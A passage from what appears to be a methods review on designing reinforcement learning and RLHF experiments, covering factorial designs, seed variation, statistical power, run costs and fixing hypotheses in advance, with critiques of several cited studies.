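Every cell of the grid uses the same reward, so both factors belong to the optimiser, and the grid can't show what a null reward would have done. It also can't show which part of PPO helped, because PPO differs from A2C in several ways at once, including clipping and repeated passes over each batch. Allchin also tried potential-based shaping, which raised the probe gap to +0.30 on parity and +0.35 on mod 3, so changes outside the optimiser can improve learning too.

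To test whether the architecture caused the failures, Allchin trained the same kind of recurrent network with supervised learning to name the hidden state. It reached 100% accuracy, even on sequences four times as long as those in training, so its failure to learn the state under A2C came from the training rather than the architecture. A Transformer given the same test reached only 54% on long parity sequences, which is close to chance. If a Transformer failed this task in reinforcement learning, the architecture could be the cause.

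With five times as much training and ten seeds, A2C's probe gap on mod 3 rose from +0.02 to +0.34, matching PPO's in the grid. Much of PPO's advantage on this task therefore came from learning faster. On parity, A2C still earned no more reward than random play, and its probe gap stayed at +0.02.

Allchin offers a possible explanation. In parity, a single random symbol makes an odd and an even count equally likely, so an early choice affects the final reward only if the network controls every later step or reacts to the random symbols. With ten steps left and half of them random on average, the chance of controlling them all is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%, so a network that hasn't yet learned to react to the random symbols gets almost no signal about its early choices.

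### The cost of a full design

A design with two rewards, two optimisers, two starting checkpoints and five seeds takes $2\times2\times2\times5=40$ runs. According to Wang and colleagues, one RLHF run takes hundreds of GPU-hours. At 200 GPU-hours per run, the full design would take 8,000 GPU-hours.

The next table shows what differences those 40 runs can detect if the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, the figure that Verma reports. The last column is the true difference that the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting.

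| Quantity | Standard error | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the reward, averaged over all conditions | 1.6 points | 4.4 points |
| Effect of the reward under one optimiser | 2.2 points | 6.3 points |
| Difference between the reward's effects under the two optimisers | 3.2 points | 8.9 points |
| Change in that difference from one checkpoint to the other | 6.3 points | 17.7 points |

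A factorial design can estimate average effects with relatively few runs because every run contributes to every comparison. If an experimenter instead used ten runs for a baseline and ten for each of three single changes, the standard error of each effect would be 2.2 points rather than 1.6. Interactions take more runs to detect, and the 5-point interaction in the invented table would take about 128.

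If 40 runs are too many, the first cells to drop are the two that combine the second optimiser with the second checkpoint. With the remaining 30 runs, the experimenter can still estimate how the reward's effect varies with the optimiser at the first checkpoint, and with the checkpoint under the first optimiser, but can no longer tell whether the optimiser's effect depends on the checkpoint, or whether the reward and the optimiser interact in the same way at both checkpoints. Dropping the second checkpoint entirely leaves 20 runs, but the conclusions apply to only one starting model.

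An experimenter who has to cut runs should cut the random-reward run under optimiser B last. Without that run in the invented table, the experimenter would have to assume that the reward adds 15 points under B, as it does under A. They would then predict a score of 15% for the missing run instead of 10%, and miss the interaction between reward and optimiser.

An experiment with more factors can drop half the cells in a balanced pattern. Wang and colleagues did this with four features, using eight edited reward models instead of all 16 combinations. The pattern keeps each feature's own effect separate from interactions between pairs of features, but it can't distinguish an interaction between headers and lists from one between closing summaries and lists of resources. Halving a design with only three factors is worse, because the effect of the checkpoint, for example, would become impossible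 to separate from the interaction between reward and optimiser, and that interaction is often what the experiment is meant to find.

Using only one seed per cell is a poor way to save runs. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) crosses five training seeds with five reward functions written by a language model. This design can show whether results vary more between rewards than between seeds, but it can't separate an interaction between reward and seed from noise, because each pair has only one run.

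Even five seeds may not be enough. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of training agents to use websites, estimates that distinguishing two conditions 18 points apart would take about 46 runs per condition when runs vary by 30 points. It also reports training runs on three draws of data, with eight seeds each. The seed explained at most 10% of the variation, and the draw of data often mattered more, so it helps to vary both the seed and the data.

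The effect of a change can vary from seed to seed. In *CircuitLens* (2026), which compares ways of selecting training problems, the estimated benefit was 0.256 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.372 between seeds. If these effects follow a normal distribution, the change would make results worse for about a quarter of seeds. Pairing runs by seed doesn't remove this variation, because it is part of the difference within each pair.

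### Fixing hypotheses in advance

A design with three factors has seven effects to test: one for each factor, three interactions between pairs, and one among all three. If none of them is real, testing each at the 5% level still gives about a 30% chance of at least one significant result. Measuring several traits raises that chance further. So before the runs start, the experimenter should write down which effect matters most, how to measure the trait, and how large a difference would be worth reporting.

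*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) shows how much this can change the same result. It compared three rewards, and the one that gave credit only for an exact match came last with all three seeds. If the rewards were equivalent, the probability of this would be 1/27 (0.037) for a reward named in advance and 3/27 (0.111) for any one of the three. The researchers had chosen beforehand to test this reward but hadn't predicted that it would lose, so they report both figures. The ranking also depends on comparing the runs after equal amounts of training. When each seed was judged at its own stopping point, the reward came last with only two of the three seeds.

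Setting a minimum effect in advance can keep a small difference from being presented as a main finding. Reveron-Fonseca's plan required the LSTM to beat an equally large memoryless network with a clock by at least 15 points. It won by 3.3 points, so the paper reports the hypothesis as unsupported even though the difference was statistically significant (corrected p = 0.041). The plan was written down but not publicly registered. Reveron-Fonseca added some of the most informative controls after seeing part of the results, and labels them exploratory.

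Before the PPO runs, Allchin planned to compare two explanations, that A2C was too weak and that a single reward at the end of each episode couldn't teach the hidden state. Because of the results, Allchin had to withdraw an earlier claim that such rewards can't do so. But the decision rule depended only on whether PPO or discounting would raise the probe gap "substantially", with no numerical threshold, and it didn't cover an interaction between the two. On mod 3, discounting helped under one optimiser and hurt under the other, so the rule doesn't lead to a clear conclusion about the credit scheme.

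Gao's paper doesn't follow its own rule for deciding when reward design dominates a result. The rule requires the reward-design term to exceed 90% of the sum of the absolute values of the elicitation and reward-design terms. For the simulated weak-prior model, the reported shares are −0.179 for elicitation and 1.179 for reward design, so the rule gives $1.179/(0.179+1.179)=0.87$, which is below the threshold. Gao instead uses the signed share of 1.18 and declares reward design dominant.
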